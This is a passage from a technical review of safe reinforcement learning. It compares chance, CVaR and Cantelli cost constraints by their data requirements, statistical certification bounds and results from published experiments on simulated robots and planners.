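In their 2025 paper on optimised certainty equivalents, Lee and colleagues avoid the budget by constraining the risk of single-step costs. Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that generalise the cut-off formula for CVaR by replacing (C − ν)₊/ε with other functions of C − ν. At a fixed cut-off, the CVaR of single-step costs is linear in the ordinary occupancy measure, so standard methods for expected cost can handle it without tracking the cost a run has already accumulated.

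The resulting guarantee implies only a weak one for whole runs. If every run has T steps and costs aren't discounted, the worst ε share of runs contains a share ε of all steps. Their average cost per step can't exceed that of the worst ε share of steps, so

CVaR of C ≤ T × CVaR of single-step costs.

No better general bound is possible. The all-or-nothing policy costs 10 at each of ten steps in a tenth of runs and nothing in the others. At ε = 0.05, its single-step CVaR is 10 and its CVaR per run is 100. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 10 per run, a designer would have to limit the single-step CVaR to 1. That limit would exclude the spread-out policy, even though it costs exactly 10 in every run.

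### What a designer keeps, replaces and loses

The table lists what happens to each component when a designer changes the constraint but keeps the rest of the algorithm.

| Component | From CVaR to chance | From chance to CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction S | kept | kept |
| Weight of a run | replaced by 1{C ≥ d} | replaced by (C − ν)₊/ε |
| Cut-off ν | dropped | added, with the largest step size |
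| Multiplier λ | kept, but recalibrated per unit of probability | kept, but recalibrated per unit of cost |
| Starting budget | replaced by the fixed limit d | replaced by ν, which moves during training |
| Critic that predicts the cost distribution | kept, to estimate P(C > d) | kept, to estimate the tail average |
| QCPO's artificial cost | not used for CVaR | replaced by an average over tolerances, still assuming deterministic dynamics |
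| Convergence theorem | kept, and the proof no longer needs VaR to change smoothly | kept, but the proof needs VaR to change smoothly |
| Trust-region bound | kept with discounting, but infinite without it | kept for a fixed ν, with the same limitation |
| Averaging the violation rates or CVaRs of several policies to certify their mixture | gained | lost |
| Cantelli constraint | kept unchanged | kept unchanged |
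| Heavier penalties for worse overruns | lost | gained |

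## How much data each constraint needs

An algorithm that learns from sampled runs has to estimate its constraint from those runs, and when the tolerance ε is small, few of them provide information about the tail. In a batch of 1,000 runs with ε = 0.01, only about ten belong to the worst 1%.

### Relative error at small tolerances

An error of half a percentage point hardly matters if the violation probability is 20%, but it makes an estimate of 0.5% useless. Tangri and Calliess therefore compare estimates by their relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value. Its square root is the relative error. Let p be the violation probability and f the probability that a run has any cost at all. For N independent runs of a fixed policy, they obtain these rates:

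| Constraint | Informative runs | Expected number | Relative variance, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (indicator) | C > d | pN | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | C > VaR | εN | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | C > 0 | fN | 1/(fN) |

With p = 0.01, about 100 of 10,000 runs violate the limit, give or take 10, so the estimated violation probability has a relative error of about 10%. If p is 0.0001, about one run in 10,000 violates the limit, and the relative error is 100%.

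A policy that meets the chance constraint has p ≤ ε, so the CVaR estimate uses at least as many runs as the violation estimate. Its accuracy depends on the tail of C. If C is exponential and ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give the average excess over VaR to within about 14%. That excess is a small part of CVaR, so the relative error in CVaR is 2.5%. With a Pareto tail of index 3, the error in the excess rises to 20%. At index 2, CVaR is still finite, but its estimate has infinite variance for any number of runs. The violation estimate has the same 10% error in all three cases.

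The rates assume that costs are never negative, that VaR is positive, that C has no atom at VaR, and that the estimates are unbiased and use no critic. The no-atom condition fails whenever the cost is a count, because VaR is then one of the possible counts. It therefore fails in IcyLake, one of the paper's test environments, where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. The relative variances measured there still followed the predicted pattern, growing for the indicator and CVaR as ε shrank and staying flat for the Cantelli constraint.

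The comparison also assumes that the slack stays in proportion to the sampled part of the constraint. In a chance constraint, the slack is the gap between p and ε. An algorithm needs to know this gap, and a small gap is hard to measure. With ε = 2% and 10,000 runs, the error is about 10% of the gap if p = 1%, but about two thirds of the gap if p = 1.8%.

Without this assumption, CVaR can need less data than its rate implies. If C is uniform between 0 and 1, the worst runs all have nearly the same cost, so for a fixed slack the constraint value gets easier to estimate as ε shrinks. The gradient doesn't get easier to estimate, because it still depends on the few runs above VaR.

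The Cantelli constraint has an advantage in fewer cases than the table suggests. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 in 99.9% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. Every run has a cost, so f = 1, but nearly all of the average of C² comes from one run in a thousand. The relative variance of that average is then about 1,000/N, no better than for the violation probability. A batch of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no failures, which would make the estimated variance zero. Tangri and Calliess exclude such policies by assuming that the informative runs don't vary too much relative to their average. The Cantelli estimate is therefore more useful for failures that ordinary runs help predict, such as those from battery wear, than for failures that come without warning.

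### Certifying a failure rate

Before deployment, an auditor needs an upper bound on the violation probability that holds with a stated confidence. If a policy's violation probability were 1%, the chance of seeing no violation in 299 independent runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 runs without a violation establish P(C > d) ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence, for any cost distribution. An auditor who wants to allow one violation needs 473 runs, and one who wants to allow two needs 628. For other small tolerances ε, the number of runs needed with no violations is about 3/ε.

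Good policies often fail such a short test. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. For that policy to pass reliably at a 1% tolerance, the test needs a few thousand runs.

The validation step in Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm needs many more runs. It accepts a policy if the observed violation rate plus half of a margin ρ is at most ε. For one constraint at 95% confidence, it uses 2 ln(40)/ρ² fresh runs, or about 295,000 when ρ is half a percentage point. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which, unlike exact binomial limits, does not account for the small variance of rare events.

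The number of simulations needed doesn't depend on the size of the system. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 simulations to bound quantiles and tail averages for a model with 17 billion states.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulations. The designer simulates a modified system in which failures are common and weights each run by the ratio of its probability under the true system to its probability under the modified one. If the true failure probability p is 0.0001, direct simulation needs about a million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the modified system fails half the time and every failure has the same weight, 0.0002, 100 runs are enough. The same method works for CVaR, but the modified system should then make failures severe as well as frequent.

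The method requires known probabilities, so it suits simulators better than real robots. The ratios multiply from step to step, so they can become very uneven in long runs. If the modified system misses one kind of failure, the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

### Certifying a tail average

The auditor can infer almost nothing about CVaR from the 299 runs, even if every run has zero cost. The auditor also needs a ceiling M on the cost of a run, or some other limit on the tail, as in the conversion from a probability limit to a CVaR limit.

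If P(C > 0) ≤ q, that conversion gives CVaR ≤ qM/ε. With d = 10, M = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, certifying CVaR ≤ 10 requires q ≤ 0.05%. The auditor needs about 6,000 runs without any cost to certify this, while 59 are enough for the chance constraint. The ratio is roughly M/d, so doubling the ceiling M roughly doubles the number of runs needed for the CVaR constraint.

Most policies have a mixture of costs, and several general bounds cover them. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proved that, for bounded costs, the probability of a given error in the usual CVaR estimate falls exponentially with the number of runs. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derived bounds that were usually tighter than Brown's in its experiments. These bounds use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which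 limits the error in the observed distribution at all cost levels at once. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding any cost level is at most 1.22 percentage points above the observed share of runs that exceed it. The upper bound on CVaR is the CVaR of the sample after replacing the lowest-cost 1.22% of runs with runs that cost M.

This upper bound depends on the ceiling but not on the lowest possible cost. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the original paper, which stated that the bound doesn't depend on the ceiling. The correction matters for safety because the ceiling is usually harder to justify than the lowest cost. The bound's margin scales with 1/ε, whereas Brown's scales with 1/√ε, so reducing the tolerance from 4% to 1% quadruples this bound's margin and doubles Brown's. However, Brown's upper bound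 requires a continuous distribution, which rules out most collision counts.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the DKW inequality is too conservative near the ends of a distribution. In the example with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, if all 10,000 runs have zero cost, the DKW method gives an upper bound of 245 on CVaR, while counting the runs with any cost gives 6. DKW allows the same error at every cost level, although the observed share of runs above a level is much more accurate when such runs are rare. Berk–Jones bounds, the alternative discussed in the paper, allow less error in the tails.

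The method in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the observed losses and uses them to divide the range up to the ceiling into bins. If losses are independent and have no ties, every allocation of a future batch among the bins is equally likely. The method moves each future loss to the top of its bin, calculates the CVaR for many random allocations and takes a high quantile of the results. Another version handles ties.

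Shi and colleagues tested this method on image and text classifiers with 200 observed and 500 future losses, all between 0 and 1. On one image dataset, the average gap between the actual and the target CVaR was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for a Berk–Jones bound. The guarantee covers the CVaR of the future batch, not of the underlying distribution, which would suit an owner who plans a known number of missions. The method still needs a ceiling on the losses, because the top bin extends to it.

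Some bounds replace the ceiling with an assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded costs whose tails shrink at least exponentially, and *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends the approach to heavy tails with a bounded moment. A moment bound works by limiting how much cost a rare event can contribute. If E[C²] ≤ 400, as for policy B, events of total probability q contribute at most 20√q to the mean cost. With ε = 0.05 and no cost in any run, about 4,800 runs are enough to certify CVaR ≤ 10. But the designer has to know the moment bound in advance, and the runs can't confirm it, for the same reason they can't confirm a ceiling.

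A single confidence band for the whole distribution can certify several requirements together. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses one to bound VaR, CVaR and related measures of a model's losses. Budde and colleagues do the same for simulations, and point out that the designer doesn't have to divide the 5% chance of error among the quantities. Their CVaR averages the lowest values of a non-negative quantity, so it needs no ceiling on that quantity, but a designer who applies their software to the highest costs still needs a ceiling on cost.

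They also show that bounds on a quantile may never tighten, however much data is collected. Suppose a cost is 1 or 2 with probability 50% each. The median is 1, but if the probabilities are even slightly uncertain, it could be 2, so any valid upper bound stays at 2. For an auditor, a violation probability of "between 49% and 51%" is more informative than a VaR of "between 1 and 2". The bounds on CVaR do tighten in this example.

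### Learning to predict VaR and CVaR

A critic has to predict risk from many states, most of which occur too rarely for the designer to average over repeated runs from each one. Critics therefore learn by minimising a loss over runs from all the states together. A statistic is elicitable if it can be learned this way with some loss.

VaR is elicitable, meaning that it can be estimated by minimising an average loss, in this case the pinball loss. For ε = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the cost exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit in the runs above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit in the rest. The two effects balance when 5% of runs lie above the prediction.

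CVaR alone has no such loss. Action a always costs 5, and action b costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise, so both have a CVaR of 5 at ε = 0.2. If minimising an expected loss gave the CVaR, 5 would be the best prediction for both actions. It would then also be the best prediction for a fair coin toss between them, because the coin toss's expected loss is the average of theirs, but the coin toss has a CVaR of 6.25.

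Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. A critic can learn both from the cut-off formula. One output, ν, learns VaR by minimising the average of ν + (C − ν)₊/ε. A second output learns the mean of the same expression by squared error, and this mean equals CVaR when ν = VaR.

A critic for the chance constraint needs only one output, because the violation probability is the mean of a 0/1 variable. A CVaR critic that predicts risk from each state must usually either have two outputs or predict the whole distribution. One output is enough if the critic uses the budget-augmented state and a fixed cut-off, because it then predicts an ordinary expected cost.

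The distinction also means that a designer comparing two critics on new runs has to score their VaR and CVaR predictions together, because a score for the CVaR predictions alone could rank the worse critic higher. The designer can still estimate the CVaR of a single finished policy by averaging its worst runs.

### Choosing a policy from the same data

Testing a finished policy takes little data because the designer chooses the policy before collecting the test runs. A learning algorithm chooses among a huge number of policies after seeing the data, and some of them will look safe by luck. Lu and Yi address this with Bellman distributional certificates, which bound the violation probabilities of all candidate policies at once. The method has five steps.

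1. For each state and action, draw n next states from a simulator that can start anywhere.
2. For each state and action, form the set of all transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those samples.
3. For a given policy, work backwards from the end of the run to compute its violation probability on the budget-augmented state. At each step, use the worst transition probabilities in the set.
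4. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is an upper bound for every policy, including one chosen after looking at the data.
5. Among the policies whose bound is below the tolerance by a small margin, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.

The same samples serve every time step and budget level, so a finer budget grid takes more computation but no more data. Lu and Yi measure the error of each step by its relative entropy. These relative entropies add up over the run, and the resulting error in any event's probability grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

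Let ω be the reward that the designer is willing to lose and ρ the safety margin in probability. Lu and Yi compare the result with the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most ε − ρ. Up to logarithms, the total number of samples needed is of order

|S||A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ω²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The best earlier bound grew with the square of the number of states. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better on every problem.

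Expressing ω as a fraction of the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ), makes the two terms easier to compare. With γ = 0.99, the largest reward is 100, so a reward loss of 0.5 is 0.5% of the maximum. That loss and a margin of half a percentage point each contribute 4 million samples per state and action, before constants and logarithms. In this sense, learning to meet a chance constraint takes about as much data as learning to earn a good reward.

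The lower bound is less informative about small tolerances, because the examples used to prove its safety term have a tolerance of about 22% plus ρ. At a tolerance of 0.1%, ρ must be below 0.1 percentage points, so the upper bound requires at least 100 million samples per state and action at γ = 0.99. A sharper analysis might show that far fewer are enough, because rare events have a small variance, as in the test of a finished policy.

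The upper bound on the data needed can also be loose in practice. With 300 state–action pairs, two possible successors for each and runs of 100 steps, a million samples per pair guarantee only that the certificate overstates the violation probability by at most 6.7 percentage points, which is more than a 5% tolerance. But in Lu and Yi's power-grid experiment, with a tolerance of 15%, 5,000 samples per pair were enough to select the best policy in all 60 trials.

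The guarantee covers deterministic policies and assumes that each action can lead to only a few next states, so it does not apply to a robot subject to continuous noise. It also assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the certificate, even though exact planning is NP-hard. The model-free algorithm doesn't need the oracle, but it finds only an approximate stationary point, and the policy it proposes may fail validation.

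### Learning bounds for quantiles and CVaR

*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the reward lost while learning to maximise a quantile of the total reward. The bound contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), where H is the number of steps and κ is the smallest jump in the relevant distributions. With κ = 0.1 and H = 10, this factor is about 200 trillion.

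Even that bound seems to need a stronger assumption. The proof relies on large jumps making a quantile insensitive to small errors. But if a total is equally likely to be 1 or 2, both jumps are large, and a tiny error can still move the median from 1 to 2. The sensitivity depends on how close the probability at the threshold is to the tolerance, which Lu and Yi's margin ρ controls.

The known results for CVaR are better. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study an agent that maximises the CVaR of its total reward, taken over the lowest outcomes. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average loss over K runs is at most of order √(|S||A|/(εK)) under a continuity assumption, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with 1/ε, which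 is consistent with only about εK of the K runs carrying information about the tail. Without the continuity assumption, their upper bound on the number of runs grows with 1/ε².

These results concern an objective, not a constraint. For a CVaR constraint, a designer can adapt the Bellman certificates by changing the starting budget and the final penalty, as in planning. Each cut-off ν then gives an upper bound on CVaR, and the designer can use the smallest bound.

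### From errors in probability to errors in CVaR

How much data the adapted certificate needs follows from the earlier bound for model errors measured by total variation. The same bound holds if the estimated violation probability is within η of the true one at every cost level between ν and M, because only these probabilities affect the average excess over ν:

error in CVaR ≤ (M − ν)η/ε,

where ν is the VaR of either the estimated or the true distribution, whichever is lower.

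*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) develops such bounds for any two distributions that are close, and recovers those of Thomas and Learned-Miller as a special case. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to agents that can't observe the full state, using samples from a substitute distribution to bound the CVaR of the original.

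A certificate for a single limit d isn't enough, because it doesn't cover costs further above d. Lu and Yi's proof bounds the error in the probability of every event in a run, so the same samples cover all cost levels and all policies.

As with model error, though, CVaR requires much higher accuracy. With M = 1,000, ν = 0 and ε = 0.05, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the violation probabilities can produce a CVaR error as large as 20, twice the limit of 10. Reducing the CVaR error to 1 requires probabilities 20 times as accurate, which takes about 400 times as much data.

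In general, this route needs a number of samples proportional to (M − ν)²/ε². The results of Brown and of Wang and colleagues suggest that a direct analysis could replace 1/ε² with 1/ε, at least for continuous costs. At ε = 0.05, that would reduce the number of samples by a factor of about 20.

Going from CVaR to the chance constraint takes no additional data. A certificate that CVaR is at most d + m also guarantees that at most a share ε of runs have a cost above d + m. The error shifts the cost limit by m but leaves the tolerance ε unchanged.

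## What side-by-side experiments found

With the same d and ε, an exact optimiser would earn at least as much reward under the chance constraint as under the CVaR constraint, and neither policy would exceed the limit in more than a fraction ε of runs. These predictions follow from the definitions, but published tests contradict both, which points to errors in training. These errors are often larger than any effect of the constraint itself.

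### An early test of both constraints

The oldest of these tests is a purchasing problem from Chow and colleagues. A buyer faces a price that starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The buyer either accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait, for up to 20 steps, and a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks later payments. The total payment is both the quantity to minimise and the cost C in the constraint, with d = 3 and ε = 0.05. The table shows results from 10,000 new runs of each trained policy.

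| Algorithm | Constraint | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on whole runs | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient on whole runs | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Policy gradient on whole runs | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR, ν updated once per run | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
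| Actor-critic | CVaR, ν updated at every step | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |

Every constrained policy met its own constraint. The two policies that learned from whole runs ended up almost alike, so the choice of constraint made little difference for them.

In the actor-critic experiments, both CVaR-constrained policies also satisfy the chance constraint, and their average cost is about a quarter lower than that of the policy trained under the chance constraint. The chance constraint is looser, so its optimum can't be worse, and the chance-constrained algorithm must have stopped well short of it. The chance-constrained policy also has a higher CVaR than even the unconstrained actor-critic policy. The chance constraint permits this, but here the severe runs didn't bring a lower average cost.

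Chow and colleagues attribute the slack in their constraints to local optima. They suggest mixing the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies until the constraint binds, because they treat CVaR as convex. CVaR isn't convex under policy mixtures, so a designer who averaged the two policies' CVaRs to choose the mixing weights would put too much weight on the risk-neutral policy.

The problem may also be too easy to show a difference between the constraints. In the printed version, the buyer pays the larger of 5 and the current price, so every run would cost more than 3 and neither constraint could be met. Judging by the reported costs, the simulation seems to have capped the price at 5 instead. With that cap, a buyer who accepted the first price would pay exactly 1 in every run, which would satisfy both constraints and beat all seven algorithms.

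### Training under CVaR and missing the chance constraint

Tangri and Calliess ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with ε = 0.02, no discounting and 30 random seeds for each method. They used three simulated tasks:

- EcoAnt: a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, with d = 150.
- PointGoal: a robot drives to randomly placed targets past hazardous areas, with d = 100.
- IcyLake: an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and each visit to an icy tile costs 1, with d = 5.5.

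The violation probabilities in the table are averages over the second half of training. A seed counts as safe if its average is at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Constraint | Violation probability | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | chance (indicator) | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | CVaR | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
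| PointGoal | CPO | chance (indicator) | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | chance (indicator) | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | CVaR | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Canary | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

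Only 57 of the 180 seeds trained under a CVaR constraint were safe. Meeting the CVaR constraint guarantees meeting the chance constraint, so the other 123 seeds must have violated both for at least part of the second half of training. A designer who relies on CVaR to enforce a failure rate therefore has to check that training met the CVaR constraint.

The optimiser often mattered more than the constraint. CPPO and CVaR-CPO both limit CVaR, but in IcyLake their violation probabilities were 35.4% and 2.0%. CPPO did slightly worse there than unconstrained PPO, which exceeded the limit in 30.8% of runs. CPO and CVaR-CPO, which are both trust-region methods but use different constraints, were much closer, at 4.1% and 2.0%.

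The stricter constraint didn't always give the safer policy either. In EcoAnt, CPO violated the limit less often than CVaR-CPO and earned 65% more reward. CPPO had over 20 times Canary's violation probability and little more than half its reward.

Canary was the most reliable method overall, with 82 of its 90 seeds safe, although CVaR-CPO matched it in PointGoal. Its violation probability was also the steadiest. In PointGoal, the standard deviation over the second half of training was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for CVaR-CPO and 3.1 for CPO.

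That reliability came more from the wide margin in Cantelli's inequality than from accurate optimisation. At ε = 0.02, the Cantelli constraint requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. The median gap was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, and every seed violated the constraint. At those gaps, the inequality guarantees that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The actual probabilities were 0.2% and 1.1% because the cost distributions were far from the worst case.

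In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended strictly inside the Cantelli constraint, so they also earned less reward than the constraint would have allowed. When Tangri and Calliess varied the tolerance in that task, with d = 15 and 500 seeds, Canary's violation probability settled between a quarter and a half of the tolerance. Its lower rewards are therefore partly due to a stricter target. CVaR-CPO might have been as safe if they had trained it at a smaller tolerance.

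### How far a normal tail understates the risk

Tangri and Calliess checked the normal approximation that WCSAC relies on against the policies Canary had learned. The limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, so a normal distribution would give violation probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The observed rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and about 30,000 times higher in PointGoal.

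These ratios are so large because Canary keeps the limit far out in the tail, where a small error in the assumed shape of the distribution has an enormous effect. A method that uses the normal formula at ε = 0.02 would put the limit much closer, at 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. There the normal distribution predicts a violation probability of 0.8%, and Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.6%. If the mean and variance are right, the true rate can therefore be at most about seven times the tolerance, which would still be a serious failure.

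Jung and colleagues saw failures of this kind in 2022, when they compared their chance-constrained QCPO with the CVaR-constrained WCSAC. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals in 1,000 steps, and touching any other object incurred a cost of 1. They set d = 15, used tolerances of 10% and 20%, and trained with 10 seeds.

QCPO kept the violation rate close to its target in all three tasks. WCSAC did so only in the simplest task, where the next goal follows a fixed rule, and not in the two with randomly placed goals. With a third algorithm, which limited the mean cost to 15, the cost exceeded 15 in about 35% of runs.

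Where both methods met the chance constraint, QCPO earned more reward, as one would expect even if both optimised perfectly. The violation rates come from the latest 100 training runs, so the standard error for a single seed with a true rate of 10% is three percentage points.

Jung and colleagues plausibly attribute WCSAC's misses to the normal approximation, but the two methods differ in their training data as well as in their constraint and tail model. QCPO learns only from recent runs, while WCSAC also reuses old ones, and this alone can change how well an algorithm estimates its current risk.

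Methods that use the normal formula can still perform well. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, used it in a trust-region method that reuses old data. They tested the method in simulation and on a real Jackal robot, which had to drive from goal to goal past randomly placed boxes. They report high rewards and the fewest total constraint violations of the methods they compared.

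### Tasks where tail constraints fail

Every method in a comparison can fail on the same task. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using standard navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step run. They ran each finished policy 100 more times and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate CVaR at ε = 0.1.

Their main navigation task, PointGoal1, is the one Tangri and Calliess reimplemented with a limit of 100. Three algorithms that constrain the mean cost had rewards of about 25, but mean costs of around 50 and CVaRs between 110 and 134. CPO, here with its usual limit on the mean, had a lower mean cost of 19, but its CVaR was still 139 and its reward was only 2.9.

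Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks:

- maximising reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the robot can stay safe
- adding the remaining budget to the state and replacing the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out
- raising λ according to the worst costs in recent runs
- training a critic to predict the upper quantiles of the cost.

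None of them brought CVaR down to 25 or below. As the penalties on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 in PointGoal1.

One possible reason is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a policy can't avoid them and still do the task. That would explain the lost reward, but not why CVaR stayed so high after the reward had gone. A robot that stood still would presumably incur little cost, so the algorithms seem to have failed to find even this simple way of being safe. Poor estimates may have contributed, since the third approach updates λ from the last ten runs, and the worst 10% of those is a single run.

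The locomotion tasks add a cost for each step on which a robot moves too fast. In the two tasks whose cost distributions had the worst tails initially, a CVaR method with optimistic exploration reached a safe CVaR without losing reward. So did a version of the method that penalised only the mean cost, and ordinary mean-constrained algorithms trained with a lower limit. If the CVaR method had been compared only with a mean constraint at the original limit, the improvement would have seemed specific to CVaR, although a stricter mean limit also achieves it.

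Lee and colleagues had more success with CVaR in navigation, where their method was the only PPO-based algorithm they considered that avoided violations entirely. In an object-pushing task, the constrained agent earned more reward than an unconstrained one. However, their method limits the CVaR of single-step costs, and they took the other algorithms' results from an earlier paper.

### Tests with a model

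Planners that simulate each plan's consequences avoid many of the problems of training. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026), a simulated robot arm inserts a box into a slot in a partly filled bookcase. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the initial camera estimate of its position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The CVaR controller simulates every candidate plan for 16 possible slots and penalises plans with a poor average margin in the worst cases.

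| Controller | Successful insertions in 11 trials | Trials with unwanted contact |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 50% of cases | 55% | 27% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 73% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 82% | 0% |
| "Chance-constrained" baseline | 50% | 0% |

Although the baseline is called chance-constrained, its constraint does not involve a probability. It plans for the average slot position and allows a small fixed shortfall in the safety margin. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about the value of allowing for uncertainty, but almost no evidence about how CVaR compares with a chance constraint.

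A real chance constraint would count how many of the 16 simulated slots lead to a violation. At a tolerance of 5%, it would allow none, because one slot in 16 is 6.25%. The CVaR controller's worst 5% is a single slot, so its constraint also requires every simulated slot to be safe. The two constraints would therefore accept the same plans at this tolerance, and the controllers could differ only in how they penalise plans that fail.

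The sample is also small. If two controllers were equally good, a gap as large as the one between six successes out of 11 (55%) and nine (82%) would arise by chance about a third of the time. The baseline's 50% isn't a possible result of 11 trials. Enwerem and colleagues also changed the tail share in both the objective and the constraint at the same time, so the improvement may not come from the constraint alone. They acknowledge that the comparison with the baseline evaluates complete controllers and doesn't isolate either use of CVaR.

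Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a more suitable design in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*. Their controller includes chance-constrained and CVaR versions of collision avoidance, which can be swapped without changing the rest of the planner. They evaluated the overall framework in simulation, indoors with 15 quadrotors and outdoors with four.

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) also formulates both constraints for one planner. It models the uncertainty as a mixture of normal distributions and divides the tolerance among them. Within each component, replacing the chance constraint with CVaR only increases the safety margin, measured in standard deviations. Experiments with such a planner can measure how much performance is lost to a wider margin, but not how the constraints respond to different tail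 shapes within a component.

Lu and Yi compared a chance constraint with a limit on expected cost, but did not test a CVaR constraint. The task was to operate a battery on a model power grid with 14 connection points while limiting line overloads. The chance constraint allowed the discounted overload cost to exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. The baseline limited the mean cost to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which guarantees that the chance constraint is also met, by Markov's inequality.

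With the true model, the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint earns 4.46376, and the best mixture under the mean limit earns 4.45525, or 0.2% less. The more important difference was in how much data the methods needed. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the chance-constrained method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. The mean-limit baseline returned none with up to 10,000 samples, because its limit left too little margin for statistical error.

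These results also bound how much reward would be lost by replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR constraint. For non-negative costs, CVaR is at most the mean divided by ε, so every policy within the mean limit also satisfies CVaR ≤ 0.3. The best deterministic policy under the mean limit earns 4.45213. The best deterministic policy under a CVaR constraint must therefore earn between 4.45213 and 4.46376, so the replacement would lose at most 0.26% of the reward in this task.

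### A fairer comparison

When one method outperforms another in these tests, the cause could be the constraint, the way the method estimates the tail, or the optimiser. The table lists what changed besides the constraint.

| Comparison | Optimisers | Tail estimates | Risk measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, actor-critic | same type | critics with different starting budgets and penalties | 10,000 fresh runs |
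| Jung and colleagues | PPO and soft actor-critic | flexible tail and normal tail | latest 100 training runs |
| Tangri and Calliess, CPO and CVaR-CPO | both trust-region | indicator and predicted distribution | second half of training |
| Enwerem and colleagues | same type | average slot and 16 possible slots | 11 trials |

All four also set the constraints without matching the policies' actual violation rates. Because CVaR usually leaves part of the tolerance unused, a CVaR-constrained policy tends to look safer and less rewarding than a chance-constrained policy with the same ε. A designer who needs a given failure rate would want to know which method earns more reward at that rate.

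A fair test would use the same optimiser, policy network, critic and number of training runs for both constraints. Both policies would see the remaining budget. Only the penalty on each run and the updates to λ and ν would differ. The experimenter would have to tune the step size for λ separately under each constraint, with equal effort.

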